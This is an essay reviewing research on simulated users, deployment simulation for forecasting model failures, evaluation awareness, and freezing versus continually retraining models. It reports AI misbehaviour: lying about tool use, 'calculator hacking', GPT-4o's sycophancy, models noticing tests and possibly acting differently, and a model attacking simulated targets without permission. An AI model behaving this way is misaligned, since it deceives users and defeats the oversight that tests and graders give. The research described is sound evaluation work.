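Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, replaced the simulated customers in τ-bench, a standard customer-service test, with people. The test has 165 tasks, 115 for an online shop and 50 for an airline. Each task gives the customer a goal and the service agent a database and a set of policies. A total of 451 adults in the United States played the customers, as did 31 language models. GPT-5.2 was the service agent throughout, so that any difference in results would come from the customers.

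The researchers compared the models with people on six measures:

- **Style:** how long, polite and varied the messages are.
- **Information:** how much the customer reveals, and how early.
- **Clarification:** how often the customer asks questions or sounds unsure.
- **Reactions:** how often the customer gets annoyed, makes accusations or changes plan.
- **Outcomes:** whether the agent succeeds as often as it does with people on tasks of similar difficulty.
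- **Ratings:** whether the simulated customer rates the service as a person would.

For the first four, each feature of the messages gets a score of

2 × min(M, H) / (M + H) × 100,

where M is the figure for the model and H the figure for people. For example, people used a polite expression in 15.3% of their messages and GPT-4o in 49.0%, which gives 2 × 15.3 / 64.3 × 100, or about 48. Equal figures would give 100. The User-Sim Index is the average of the six measures, each on a scale from 0 to 100.

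The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Different groups of people, compared with one another, scored 92.7, which is a fairer target than 100 because people differ too. Outside the GPT series, a model's general ability was a poor guide to how realistically it simulated a customer. None of the 31 models is among today's strongest, but this weak link between ability and realism gives little reason to expect newer models to simulate customers well by default.

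The simulated customers made the agent's job easier. In one task, where the customer wants to return an air purifier, the person playing the customer typed just the name and postcode the agent asked for, later couldn't say which order it was, and took eight turns to finish. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, wrote full, courteous sentences and finished in three. Across all messages, 1% of GPT-4o's had three words or fewer, compared with 29% of people's. When the agent made a mistake, people tended to complain or repeat themselves, while simulators politely suggested trying something else.

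The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators, a gap of about 14 percentage points. The people were only playing customers, and none of them would lose money if the refund never arrived. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) also points out that a simulated customer in τ-bench can't reject its assigned goal, whereas a real customer can lose interest and leave. The gap between simulators and paying customers could therefore be larger.

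Whether simulated tests predict real use also depends on what counts as success. τ-bench checks whether the database ends up in the expected state. In 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check, the person thought the agent had succeeded, and in a third of those that passed, the person thought it had failed or only partly succeeded. Some disagreement is natural, since customers can't see the database and a correct refusal still leaves them without a refund. But the shop has to decide whether to predict correct records or satisfied customers. Simulated ratings predict satisfaction poorly. GPT-5.1 overestimated how human-like people found the agent by 55% of the rating scale.

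### Which simulator, and which customers

Changing only the simulator can change a test's result. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept GPT-4o as the service agent and changed only the model playing the customer in τ-bench's 115 shop tasks. The agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. If the shop tested last year's service model with one simulator and this year's with another, it could mistake a difference this large for an improvement in the service model.

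The researchers then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to attempt 18 of the tasks. They chose three tasks at each of six difficulty levels, according to how many of five simulated attempts had succeeded. To measure how well simulation predicted the results with people, they calculated

E = Σ_i w_i × |s_i(people) − s_i(simulated)|,

where s_i is the success rate at difficulty level i and w_i is the share of the human conversations at that level. Zhou, Sun and colleagues used a version of the same measure for outcomes.

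For the American participants, E was 15.1 percentage points, but the overall success rates differed by only about five points because errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out. Simulated success averaged 50% across the six levels because of how the researchers chose the tasks, and success with people averaged 45.2%. Tasks that had always failed with simulated customers succeeded 30.8% of the time with people, while tasks that had succeeded 60% of the time in simulation succeeded only 39.0% of the time with people.

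Luck may explain some of the surprising result on the hardest tasks. With only five attempts per task, a model that happened to fail all five would probably do better on another five, even with the same simulator. Luck of this kind is a weaker explanation for the drop on the moderately difficult tasks.

Simulation also predicted results better for some groups than for others. These are the figures for participants aged 18 to 34:

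| Participants | Prediction error, E | Agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 13.0 | 49.2% |
| Kenya | 15.6 | 43.5% |
| Nigeria | 17.6 | 43.7% |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 18.9 | 41.0% |
| India | 18.9 | 46.2% |

The differences in success between countries were small enough to be chance, but the difference between the two American dialects was too large for that, even after Seshadri and colleagues accounted for age, education and experience with AI. Across all ages, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English, and the prediction errors were 11.7 and 20.3. Among people over 55, the success rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, though the lower rate comes from only 22 people. A shop that tested its agent only with simulated customers would not find out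 that it would serve some real customers much worse.

Simulated tests might also lead the shop to fix the wrong problems. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people, and judged who had caused each failure. The agent alone was responsible for 48.9% of the simulated failures but only 24.5% of those with people. With people, the customer was the main cause in 62.2% of cases, usually through ambiguity, misunderstanding or doing only part of what the task required. Engineers relying on the simulated failures would work on how the model uses its tools, when real customers need the model to notice that they have left out part of a request.

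### Making simulated customers more realistic

The simplest remedy is to tell the simulator to act more like a person. Zhou, Sun and colleagues instructed GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express doubt and show frustration. On 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people. But the share expressing uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the 6% for people, and the overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. Seshadri and colleagues had more success when they only told the simulator to limit politeness. This reduced the prediction error for some of the groups that simulation had matched worst.

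Another remedy is to train the simulator on real conversations. Li and colleagues' survey of text simulators reports that assistants score substantially lower with user models trained this way than with ordinary simulators. But a lower score for the assistant doesn't prove that the simulator is realistic. One such model, UserLM-8B, scored only 62.0 on the User-Sim Index, and sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as the customer-service agent. Zhou, Sun and colleagues think agents did badly with it because it had trouble following its role. Training may help more when simulators are used to rate conversations. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), simulators rated 909 tutoring and document-writing conversations, and the trained simulators' ratings followed those of the human users more closely than the untrained simulators' did.

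Developers also need a way to recognise a good simulator. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, tested existing measures of simulator quality by planting ten faults in simulated users. They told one to approve broken work, for instance, and another to favour a particular agent. Three sets of measures detected five or six of the ten faults, and the measures from *Mind the Sim2Real Gap* detected none. A simulator could therefore score well on the index and still be useless for telling good work from bad. The tasks involved making things such as web apps and games, so this result doesn't overturn the customer-service findings.

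Zhou, Hsu and colleagues then designed their own measures with those gaps in mind, and these detected all ten faults, as expected. They used the measures to compare six simulators on 351 real sessions. The simulator that ranked agents most accurately was not the one that behaved most like the users. A rough imitation may therefore be good enough for choosing between two versions of the shop's model, even if it can't be used to estimate how often either will fail.

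### Replaying real conversations

A developer that already has real users can avoid imitating them. In June 2026, OpenAI published a method called deployment simulation, which Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe in detail. It works like this:

1. **Sample.** Draw conversations at random from recent use of the current model, and remove information that identifies the user.
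2. **Cut.** Pick one of the user's messages and delete everything after it, including the current model's reply.
3. **Answer.** Have the new model write a reply to the conversation so far.
4. **Search.** Run an automated audit of the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
5. **Count.** Have another model check each reply for the listed kinds. The share of replies with a given failure is the forecast for that failure.
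6. **Compare.** After release, apply the same checks to real conversations with the new model.

Before releasing model X, a developer can measure how often it fails in a given way when answering conversations taken from the use of model Y. The method uses this rate, r(X → Y), to estimate r(X), the rate of the same failure when people use X.

For the shop, this means testing the new model on last month's customer messages, which contain the typos, half-finished requests and odd dialects that a simulator gets wrong. As with any recording, however, the test covers only one reply at a time. Williams and colleagues simulated several turns in early experiments, but this made no meaningful difference to the forecasts.

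The researchers tested the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four models in the GPT-5 series. They tracked 20 kinds of failure, from hateful content to lying about tool use. The conversations came only from users who let OpenAI use their data, and excluded business accounts and anything with an attached file, so the rates cover only part of ChatGPT's use. The researchers made the forecasts for GPT-5.4 without seeing the real results, but reconstructed the forecasts for earlier models afterwards.

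### How accurate the forecasts were

OpenAI's usual safety tests include hard prompts, which are real messages that led earlier models to misbehave. Williams and colleagues compared how well these prompts and deployment simulation predicted whether a failure would become more or less common with a new model. In 13 cases, the real rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them (92%), and the hard prompts did so in 7 (54%).

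The hard prompts did slightly better than their six misses suggest. Three of those were on extremist content, where no model failed any prompt, so the test predicted no direction of change. When the researchers included small changes, deployment simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the hard prompts were right in 16.

A tougher rival is the assumption that the new model will fail exactly as often as the old one. For GPT-5.4, deployment simulation came closer to the real rate for 11 of the 20 kinds of failure, and a statistical test of the overall results found no sign of an advantage (p ≈ 0.66). These are some of the figures, per 100,000 replies:

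| Failure | GPT-5.2 in real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser to do a sum while behaving as though it had searched for something. This became three times as common, although the forecast was that it would almost disappear, so the forecast was too low by a factor of 21. Most errors were far smaller. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives a median error of 1.5 times across all forecasts, so a real rate of 10 would typically come with a forecast of about 7 or 15.

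The overall test gives more weight to common failures. If a forecast is p, and K out of N real replies turn out to be bad, its score is

−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N,

with lower scores being better. The large gain on lying about tools and the large loss on made-up facts nearly cancelled out, and calculator hacking accounted for most of what was left. A few kinds of failure therefore decided the result.

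Deployment simulation did best when failure rates changed substantially, which is when forecasts are most needed. It beat the assumption of no change for 8 of the 11 kinds of failure whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the 9 that changed less. When a rate changes little, the old rate is very hard to improve on, and any consistent bias in the simulation adds error. The developer doesn't know beforehand which rates will change. A forecast of a sharp rise or fall is a good reason to investigate, but it could also result from a fault in the simulation.

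The history of the analysis is another reason for modest expectations. The researchers registered their forecasts before GPT-5.4's release and revised them afterwards, before anyone on the team had looked at the real results. After looking, they found two mistakes, one of which was a mistyped rate for made-up facts (74 instead of 267.7) that had made the assumption of no change look worse than it was. Deployment simulation had appeared slightly ahead, but was slightly behind after the corrections. The researchers published all three sets of results.

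The search for unlisted failures had one success. Williams and colleagues found that an audit of simulated conversations would have revealed calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1, before that model's release. It was the only new kind of misconduct they knew of in this period, and it was fairly common, so this result doesn't show how many subtler problems the audit would miss.

### Where the errors came from

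A forecast can go wrong because the test environment differs from the real product, or because people's conversations change between one model and the next. To separate the two causes, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 answer its *own* users' conversations a second time, in the test environment. The total error is then a product:

r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)].

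In the first bracket, the model and the source of the conversations are the same, so a value other than 1 indicates a difference between the test environment and the real product. In the second, only the conversations differ. If one value is above 1 and the other below, they can partly cancel.

The test environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated the replies with different software from the system that serves ChatGPT. They say they have since fixed this. Tools also make the environment harder to reproduce, because a web search repeated two months later may return different pages.

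This result is encouraging for supporters of simulation. Changes in what people wrote, which include the unforeseen inputs that sceptics worry about most, mattered less than the poor copy of the developer's own product, and engineers can improve that copy. However, the result comes from successive versions of one chat service, released a few months apart. Conversations change even over that time, and the researchers think using only the most recent ones would have reduced the error further.

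### Whether a model can tell it is being tested

Any test can mislead if the model recognises it and behaves differently as a result. This recognition is called evaluation awareness. Williams and colleagues measured it in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They had a separate copy of the model read each conversation and classify it as real use or a test. They also checked the model's written reasoning for statements that it was being tested for alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend), and for thoughts about how someone would grade or monitor it.

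| Sign of evaluation awareness | Real use | Deployment simulation | Standard tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test when asked | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoned that it was an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0–26.8% |
| Reasoned about grading or monitoring | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76.0% |

The standard tests were easy to spot mainly because of their format, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called "solution.py". The real conversations that the model misclassified were mostly from people trying out its abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

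A model that knows it is taking a maths exam has little reason to answer differently, and in the tests of ability none of the reasoning mentioned an alignment test. Recognising a test matters more in tests of scheming and reward hacking, which produced the high figures in the last two rows, because a model that behaves well only when it knows it is being tested would give a dangerously false result.

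Replayed conversations may become less convincing to newer models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks that OpenAI's staff had given to earlier models. Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original work. The comparison with the original work is rough because several different models did that work.

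Astra received 34 flags for serious misconduct in that simulation and Sol received 73. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model's reasoning showed awareness of being tested, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This makes it less likely that Astra behaved better because it noticed the test more often, though a model could notice a test without writing so in its reasoning.

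Awareness was far more common in invented scenarios. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found it in 41% to 51% of Astra's attempts, depending on how much the model reasoned. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment. In simulated security exercises run by the UK's AI Security Institute, Astra sometimes attacked targets without permission. But it often considered that the setting might be simulated, and sometimes correctly identified flaws in the simulation, so the institute couldn't tell whether Astra would also have attacked real targets without permission.

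### Simulating the tools

To replay a chat, a model only has to write a reply. But a coding agent may use its tools hundreds of times in one session, and letting an unreleased model use them on live systems would be dangerous. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model simulate the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used Codex, the company's coding agent.

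To make the responses realistic, they gave the simulator:

- the record of the original session, so that a repeated command could get the original response
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in which it could run commands that didn't need the network
- a searchable collection of tool calls and responses from other sessions
- access to network services that allowed it to read but not change anything

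They then showed a judge model the real ending of a session and a simulated one, and asked which was real. The judge chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time without these aids and 49.5% of the time with all of them, almost exactly the 50% expected from guessing.

That figure may make the simulator look slightly more realistic than it is. GPT-5.4 was both the simulator and the judge, and the researchers had refined the simulator's instructions over eight rounds against this kind of judge, while also trying to make the judge stricter. Another judge might notice differences that GPT-5.4 missed. In the simulation for GPT-6 Astra, the judge was GPT-5.6 Sol, which chose the simulated session 42.6% of the time.

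Comparing how a model behaves in simulated and real sessions is more useful than testing whether the simulation looks real. When GPT-5.4 repeated its own sessions with simulated tools, OpenAI found rates of misconduct close to the real ones, just about within the margin of error. The same check had exposed the faulty environment for ChatGPT, so this result is good evidence that simulated tools can work in coding. The record of the original session helps less when a new model takes a very different approach, which is also when its behaviour is hardest to predict.

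The appliance shop could copy most of this. Its simulated order system could start from each customer's real records as they stood on the day of the conversation and imitate how the real system responded, including the timeouts.

### Public conversations as a substitute

Researchers outside a company usually can't see its users' conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public set of a million conversations that people agreed to share in 2023 and 2024 in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Williams and colleagues had three newer models answer 100,000 of these conversations and used the failure rates to forecast those in real use. The average forecast was wrong by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts were also right 63.9% of the time about which of two models would have the lower rate of a given failure,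 compared with 50% for guessing.

Sheahan and Carroll (2026) report in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking on WildChat at about the same rate as in real use, although the people who wrote those messages had never encountered the problem. Outsiders can also make such predictions without seeing a model's private reasoning. When Williams and colleagues hid the reasoning from the grader, the average error for misconduct rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance.

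WildChat is much weaker for tool use. Six of the tracked failures, such as claiming to have finished a task, are closely tied to tool use, and Sheahan and Carroll found errors about 37 times larger for these than for the rest. Two-thirds of the conversations they sampled have at most two user messages, and very few resemble the long tasks people now give agents.

Public conversations also allow comparisons between companies, because anyone can use the same ones. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four companies answer 10,000 WildChat messages, and used GPT-5.4 to flag any misconduct. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates elaborate scenarios to provoke serious misconduct. For those 11, the WildChat and Petri rankings were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.97.

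Sheahan and Carroll say they don't know which of two explanations for this agreement is right. Ordinary chats may reveal something about how a model would behave when the stakes are high. Or Petri's overall score may depend mostly on everyday faults, such as making things up or agreeing too readily, in which case neither test gives much information about rare, serious misconduct.

### What replayed conversations leave out

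A replay contains only what people asked the old model to do. Suppose the shop's new model can book repairs. The old model couldn't, so last month's customers rarely asked for one, and the replay will contain few such requests and no record of how the booking system responds. People also tend to bring harder problems to a more capable model. Williams and colleagues warn that their results, which come from fairly similar models, are not evidence that the method can handle a sudden change in what a model can do. A shop releasing its first model has nothing to replay and must begin with invented customers or with conversations between customers and its human staff.

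If the grader can't recognise some kind of deception, it will miss it both in the simulation and when the same checks are repeated on real use after release, so the forecast will look accurate. For several kinds of misconduct, the grader relies on the model's written reasoning to judge what the model intended. If a future model's reasoning is shorter or less candid, the grader could undercount misconduct in both settings.

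Rare failures are the hardest to forecast. OpenAI says its tests can't measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages, and as calculated earlier, a test of a million conversations would usually miss a disaster that occurs once in ten million. Williams and colleagues suggest including more of the conversations in which trouble is likely, then correcting the estimate for their overrepresentation. Even with about 700,000 real conversations after GPT-5.4's release, they could rule out new kinds of misconduct only at rates above about 3 in 100,000, assuming that their audit finds anything that occurs at least ten times. For rarer dangers, OpenAI still relies on people, and on programs designed to make the model fail.

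## The case for freezing a model and retraining it at intervals

However realistic a pre-release test is, its results apply only to the model version tested. Supporters of freezing therefore want customers to use exactly the version that passed.

### The release cycle

For the shop, one turn of the cycle might go like this:

1. **Freeze.** Engineers finish training and save the weights under a version name.
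2. **Test.** They try the model on simulated customers and replayed conversations.
3. **Release.** A small share of customers gets the new version first, then everyone.
4. **Watch.** Staff check a random sample of replies, and software looks for changes in what customers write about.
5. **Gather.** Engineers collect recent conversations, remove personal details and correct the bad replies.
6. **Retrain.** They train a new version on old and new examples while the current one continues to serve customers.
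7. **Test again.** The new version takes the same tests as the old one, plus tests for any problems found since.
8. **Replace.** If it passes, it takes over, and the shop keeps the old weights in storage.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the separation between learning and use that makes periodic retraining work. The model doesn't learn while users are talking to it.

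### A test result applies to the version tested

Suppose the shop runs 3,000 test conversations and finds no serious failures. By the same calculation as for coverage, it can be about 95% confident that the serious failure rate on similar conversations is below 0.1%. This result holds as long as the weights stay fixed and real messages resemble the test messages. If the weights change every night, the shop would strictly need to run another 3,000 test conversations every morning.

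One night's update usually changes a model little, so most of the previous day's test result probably still holds, but it is hard to know how much. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests limiting how far a model may drift before somebody has to test it again, but says the theory for setting such limits is immature. It also warns that a model under constant testing could learn from the tests and get better at passing them. A developer can avoid this by testing a copy that doesn't learn, which amounts to freezing the model during the test.

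### Comparing and restoring versions

When a frozen model starts doing worse, engineers know the weights haven't changed. They can run the same version on last month's messages, and if it still does well, they can look for a change in the customers or in the surrounding software.

Fixed versions also make it easier to work out who caused a problem. *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) describes a hypothetical case in which a developer trains a model not to discriminate by race. A software company adapts it for insurers, and an insurance agent's everyday use then unintentionally changes it until it discriminates against clients. It is hard to say which of the three should be liable. If the weights had stayed fixed at each stage, an investigator could at least test the version that each party handed on.

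A developer can also return to an earlier frozen version, as OpenAI did in April 2025 with GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update had made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and urge them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday, and the problem was clear by Sunday. Late that night, the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, to limit the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

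A developer can save copies of a continually learning model too, but then has to find the last good one. If the flattery had developed gradually over three months, going back to a copy from before it started would also have discarded three months of useful learning.

The release process, however, did not catch the fault. The update went through tests of maths, coding and chat, safety checks, hands-on use by expert staff and a trial with a small number of users. None of the tests specifically measured flattery, and the trial users seemed to like the new version. Some of the experts said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the favourable test and trial results and released it. Having a frozen earlier version allowed the company to reverse the update, but did not help it notice the problem.

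### Keeping users from changing the weights

For the GPT-4o update, OpenAI added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable replies. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, although each change had looked beneficial by itself.

This happened even though OpenAI trained the update separately and had time to inspect it. A model that learns during conversations would act on such ratings without anyone checking first. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative gives the example of a coding assistant that refuses a risky request from a user, who then explains that they test security for a living. Such explanations are often true. If the assistant learns from what satisfies users, it may learn to give in whenever somebody objects to a refusal, even though nobody has attacked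 it. The shop's model could similarly learn to stop asking for receipts, because most customers who argue about receipts are honest.

A customer can still talk a frozen model into a bad refund, but doing so doesn't change the model for the next customer. Retraining lets users' conversations back into the training data, but engineers can first examine the whole batch and remove anything suspicious. The essay *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* points out that an attacker could feed harmful examples to a continually learning model one at a time, which makes them much harder to detect than when a filter sees the entire dataset. Filtering a batch can also miss problems, as it did with the thumbs-up data, where each rating was harmless and only the overall pattern caused trouble.

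### Safety training comes last

The same essay says that safety measures currently have a "last-mover advantage", because the developer can do safety training last and no further training will change the weights before the next version. If the model learns on the job, its most recent training instead reinforces whatever the job rewards. The essay compares this to people paid by the hour, who can become less honest about how they spend their time.

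A model's refusals depend on the same weights as its skills, so an update meant to improve one can damage the other. Developers also sometimes filter dangerous material out of the pre-training data, and a model that keeps learning while in use could learn it anyway. A frozen model can read such material too, but it can only use as much as fits in the conversation.

A supporter of continual learning could reply that the developer can repeat the safety training. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests doing a small amount every day before the model goes back to its users. This seems a sensible compromise, but it reintroduces a release cycle, though a shorter one, and the developer would still want to test the result.

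### Rules for a finished product

Regulators have also mostly worked with products that stay the same after approval. In the United States, a company that changes a medical device in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness generally has to apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again. AI software may need frequent changes, so the agency now lets companies describe them in advance. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that such a plan contain three things:

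- a description of the planned changes
- the method for developing, testing and releasing them
- an assessment of their effects, including the risks

If the agency authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without applying again. The 2024 edition of the FDA's guidance covers software that updates itself as well as software that people retrain. The method has to include pass marks set in advance. For example, a company that sells software for finding fractures in X-rays could plan to retrain it on images from new hospitals and release the retrained version only if it misses no more fractures than before.

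Even with a plan, the originally approved version remains the point of comparison for later devices. Companies often get a device approved by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. If the older device has a change plan, the FDA requires the company to compare its new device with the version from before any of the planned changes.

The European Union's AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems, which include some biometric systems. The European Commission's *Article 43* page says that a provider must have such a system reassessed after a "substantial modification". Changes from the system's learning don't count if the provider determined them in advance and documented them for the first assessment. Under the explanatory *Recital 128*, also on the European Commission's site, a system counts as new after other changes that may affect compliance, such as a new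 software architecture. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) has since amended Article 43, but the Commission's page still shows the earlier wording.

So neither set of rules bans learning after release, but both require somebody to specify beforehand what will change and how much. This is feasible for a fracture detector but much harder for a model that learns from whatever its users write.

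This is a practical reason to freeze a model in a regulated industry, but it is weak evidence that freezing is safer, because regulators wrote the rules with existing products in mind. Wilf-Townsend treats the mismatch between the rules and models that keep learning as a problem with the rules. For example, the AI Act and California's SB 53 regulate some models based on the computing power used to train them, but that measure could underestimate a model that gains abilities in use.

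### What freezing leaves unsolved

A model with frozen weights can still be part of a system that changes every day. Its reply depends on the weights, the system prompt, any saved notes about the customer, the documents it finds and the customer's message, but freezing keeps only the weights constant. OpenAI's emergency change to the system prompt altered GPT-4o's behaviour without changing the weights. OpenAI also found that in some cases the model's memory of a user made its flattery worse.

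Supporters of freezing can answer that notes and documents are easier to control than weights. If the shop's model finds an outdated returns policy, an employee can delete the file, whereas nobody knows how to reliably remove one harmful lesson from the weights. This is a good answer for a short policy document, but a less convincing one for months of notes on thousands of customers, which no employee will read in full. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* adds that a developer would find it hard to invent realistic long-term memories for testing before release. To get the full benefit of freezing, the shop would have to save the prompt, notes and documents with each version of the weights, and test them together.

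Another drawback of retraining at intervals is that every retrained model is a new model, so the shop has to establish its reliability from the beginning. The earlier 3,000 conversations show only that the old version was reliable. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year, and concluded from the last of them that there is no such thing as a "small" launch. The drawback is greater for a model that changes every night. The shop can also reduce the work in each new round of testing by giving both versions the same test conversations and reading only the replies that differ.

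A harder problem is that everyone using a version shares its faults. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time of the rollback, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If a frozen model gets a new consumer law wrong, it will give the same wrong advice in every conversation until somebody replaces it, however many customers correct it. A gradual release limits the damage from faults introduced by a new version, but not from those that appear later because the world has changed.

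Shared faults do have one advantage, since many people notice them and one repair fixes them for everyone. If every customer's copy learned separately, most faults would affect fewer people, but the developer might never hear about some of them. One shared version seems preferable when a mistake is minor and shows up quickly, but it could be much worse when a mistake is serious and takes months to discover.

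### How often to retrain

The longer a version stays in use, the more these out-of-date answers cost, but each retraining costs money too. Suppose the weekly cost of being out of date starts at zero and grows by *a* dollars each week. Over T weeks it adds up to aT²/2. If each retraining costs C, including the tests, then

average weekly cost = C/T + aT/2.

A short interval makes the first part large, and a long one makes the second part large. The total is lowest when the two are equal, at

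T = √(2C/a).

If C is $100,000 and *a* is $2,000, the best interval is √100, or 10 weeks. On average, the shop then spends $10,000 a week on retraining and loses $10,000 a week to outdated answers.

The estimate doesn't have to be precise. Retraining every five weeks or every twenty would cost $25,000 a week, only a quarter more than the minimum of $20,000.

C should also include the expected damage from bad releases. If one release in a hundred causes $2 million of damage, this adds $20,000 to C and lengthens the best interval to about 11 weeks. If training and testing take three weeks, each version is already three weeks out of date when it is released, which costs another $6,000 a week. Faster testing would reduce this cost, but it is the same at every interval, so it doesn't affect how often to retrain.

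Under the same formula and with the same *a*, retraining every night would be best only if each round of training and testing cost about $20. Supporters of continual learning can accept the formula and argue that updates are becoming cheap, or that being out of date costs more than $2,000 a week, and both could well be true for some products. Wilf-Townsend notes that the coding company Cursor updates its Tab model several times a day. The formula's assumption of steady growth is also a simplification, because real models don't always fall behind at a constant rate.

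### When to retrain early

Some changes are sudden. Suppose the shop buys a furniture company, and bad replies about sofas immediately start to cost it $50,000 a week. If the shop retrains every ten weeks, a change at a random moment comes on average five weeks before the next retraining, so waiting would cost an average of $250,000, while retraining at once would cost $100,000. The shop can reduce the loss in the meantime by changing the model's instructions or sending sofa questions to staff, but it still needs a trigger, which is a rule for starting a retraining early.

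Flynn (2026), in *COMPASS*, tested one such rule. His method sorts incoming messages into clusters by meaning and compares each cluster's current share with its share at the last training. The comparison uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P_k log(P_k / M_k) + ½ Σ Q_k log(Q_k / M_k),

where P_k and Q_k are the old and new shares of cluster k, and M_k is the average of the two. The result is zero if the shares are the same, and it rises as they move apart. When it passes a chosen threshold, the system updates the model.

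Flynn simulated changing use with exam questions. The questions began with 27 mostly introductory subjects, moved to advanced science, then the humanities, then professional subjects such as law and accounting, and finally returned to some of the original subjects. This made four real changes, with about 2,000 questions per language in each period. The results for one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, were:

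| Threshold | Updates | False alarms | Average delay (questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 12 | 66.7% | 0 |
| 0.10 | 7 | 42.9% | 100 |
| 0.15 | 4 | 0% | 400 |
| 0.20 | 3 | 0% | 900 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 0% | 1,500 |
| 0.30 | 1 | 0% | 1,800 |

At the lowest threshold, the system reacted immediately, but eight of its twelve updates were unnecessary. At the highest, it missed three of the four changes, and its delay was nearly a full period. Flynn recommends a threshold of 0.15, at which the system caught all four changes without a false alarm. The paper's table gives the delay at this threshold as 400 questions, while its text gives 2,180. The table's figure is more plausible, because 2,180 questions is longer than a period.

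Flynn tested the 0.15 threshold on only four simulated changes, and it looks best partly because Flynn chose it after seeing those results. The right threshold also depends on the clusters. When disputed charges rose from 10% of the shop's conversations to 40%, the model's score fell by more than ten points. With only two clusters, deliveries and disputes, the divergence is about 0.06 using natural logarithms, or 0.09 using base 2, so a threshold of 0.15 would never have triggered an update. Flynn expects developers to adjust the threshold for each language, and the shop would have to adjust it for its own customers.

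A trigger of this kind also measures only what people ask. If the shop shortens its returns period and customers keep asking the same questions, the shares stay the same while the correct answers change. To detect this, the shop needs a second trigger based on mistakes, such as the number of wrong replies in a sample that staff check every week. Faulty order records could also set it off, so it may be wise to investigate each alarm and have a person decide whether to retrain.

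### How much old data to keep

After deciding to retrain, the shop has to choose how much weight to give to older conversations. The newest ones are the most relevant, but there may be too few of them to learn from reliably. Jeong, Johari and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Empirical Risk Minimization under Temporal Distribution Shifts*, work out how to balance the two. Let β_k be the weight on the data from k periods ago, with all the weights adding up to 1. Under their assumptions, the expected extra error in the next period is proportional to

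δ²(β) + Σ β_k² r_k.

The first term measures how much the weighted mixture of past periods differs from the next one. The second measures the noise from limited data, and r_k is larger when period k has fewer examples. With four batches of equal size, the second term is r/4 if we weight them equally and r if we use only the newest batch.

Three common habits turn out to be the best choice in different circumstances:

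- **Use everything equally** when the batches are so small that noise matters more than change.
- **Use mostly the newest batch** when there is plenty of data and each period depends mainly on the one before it.
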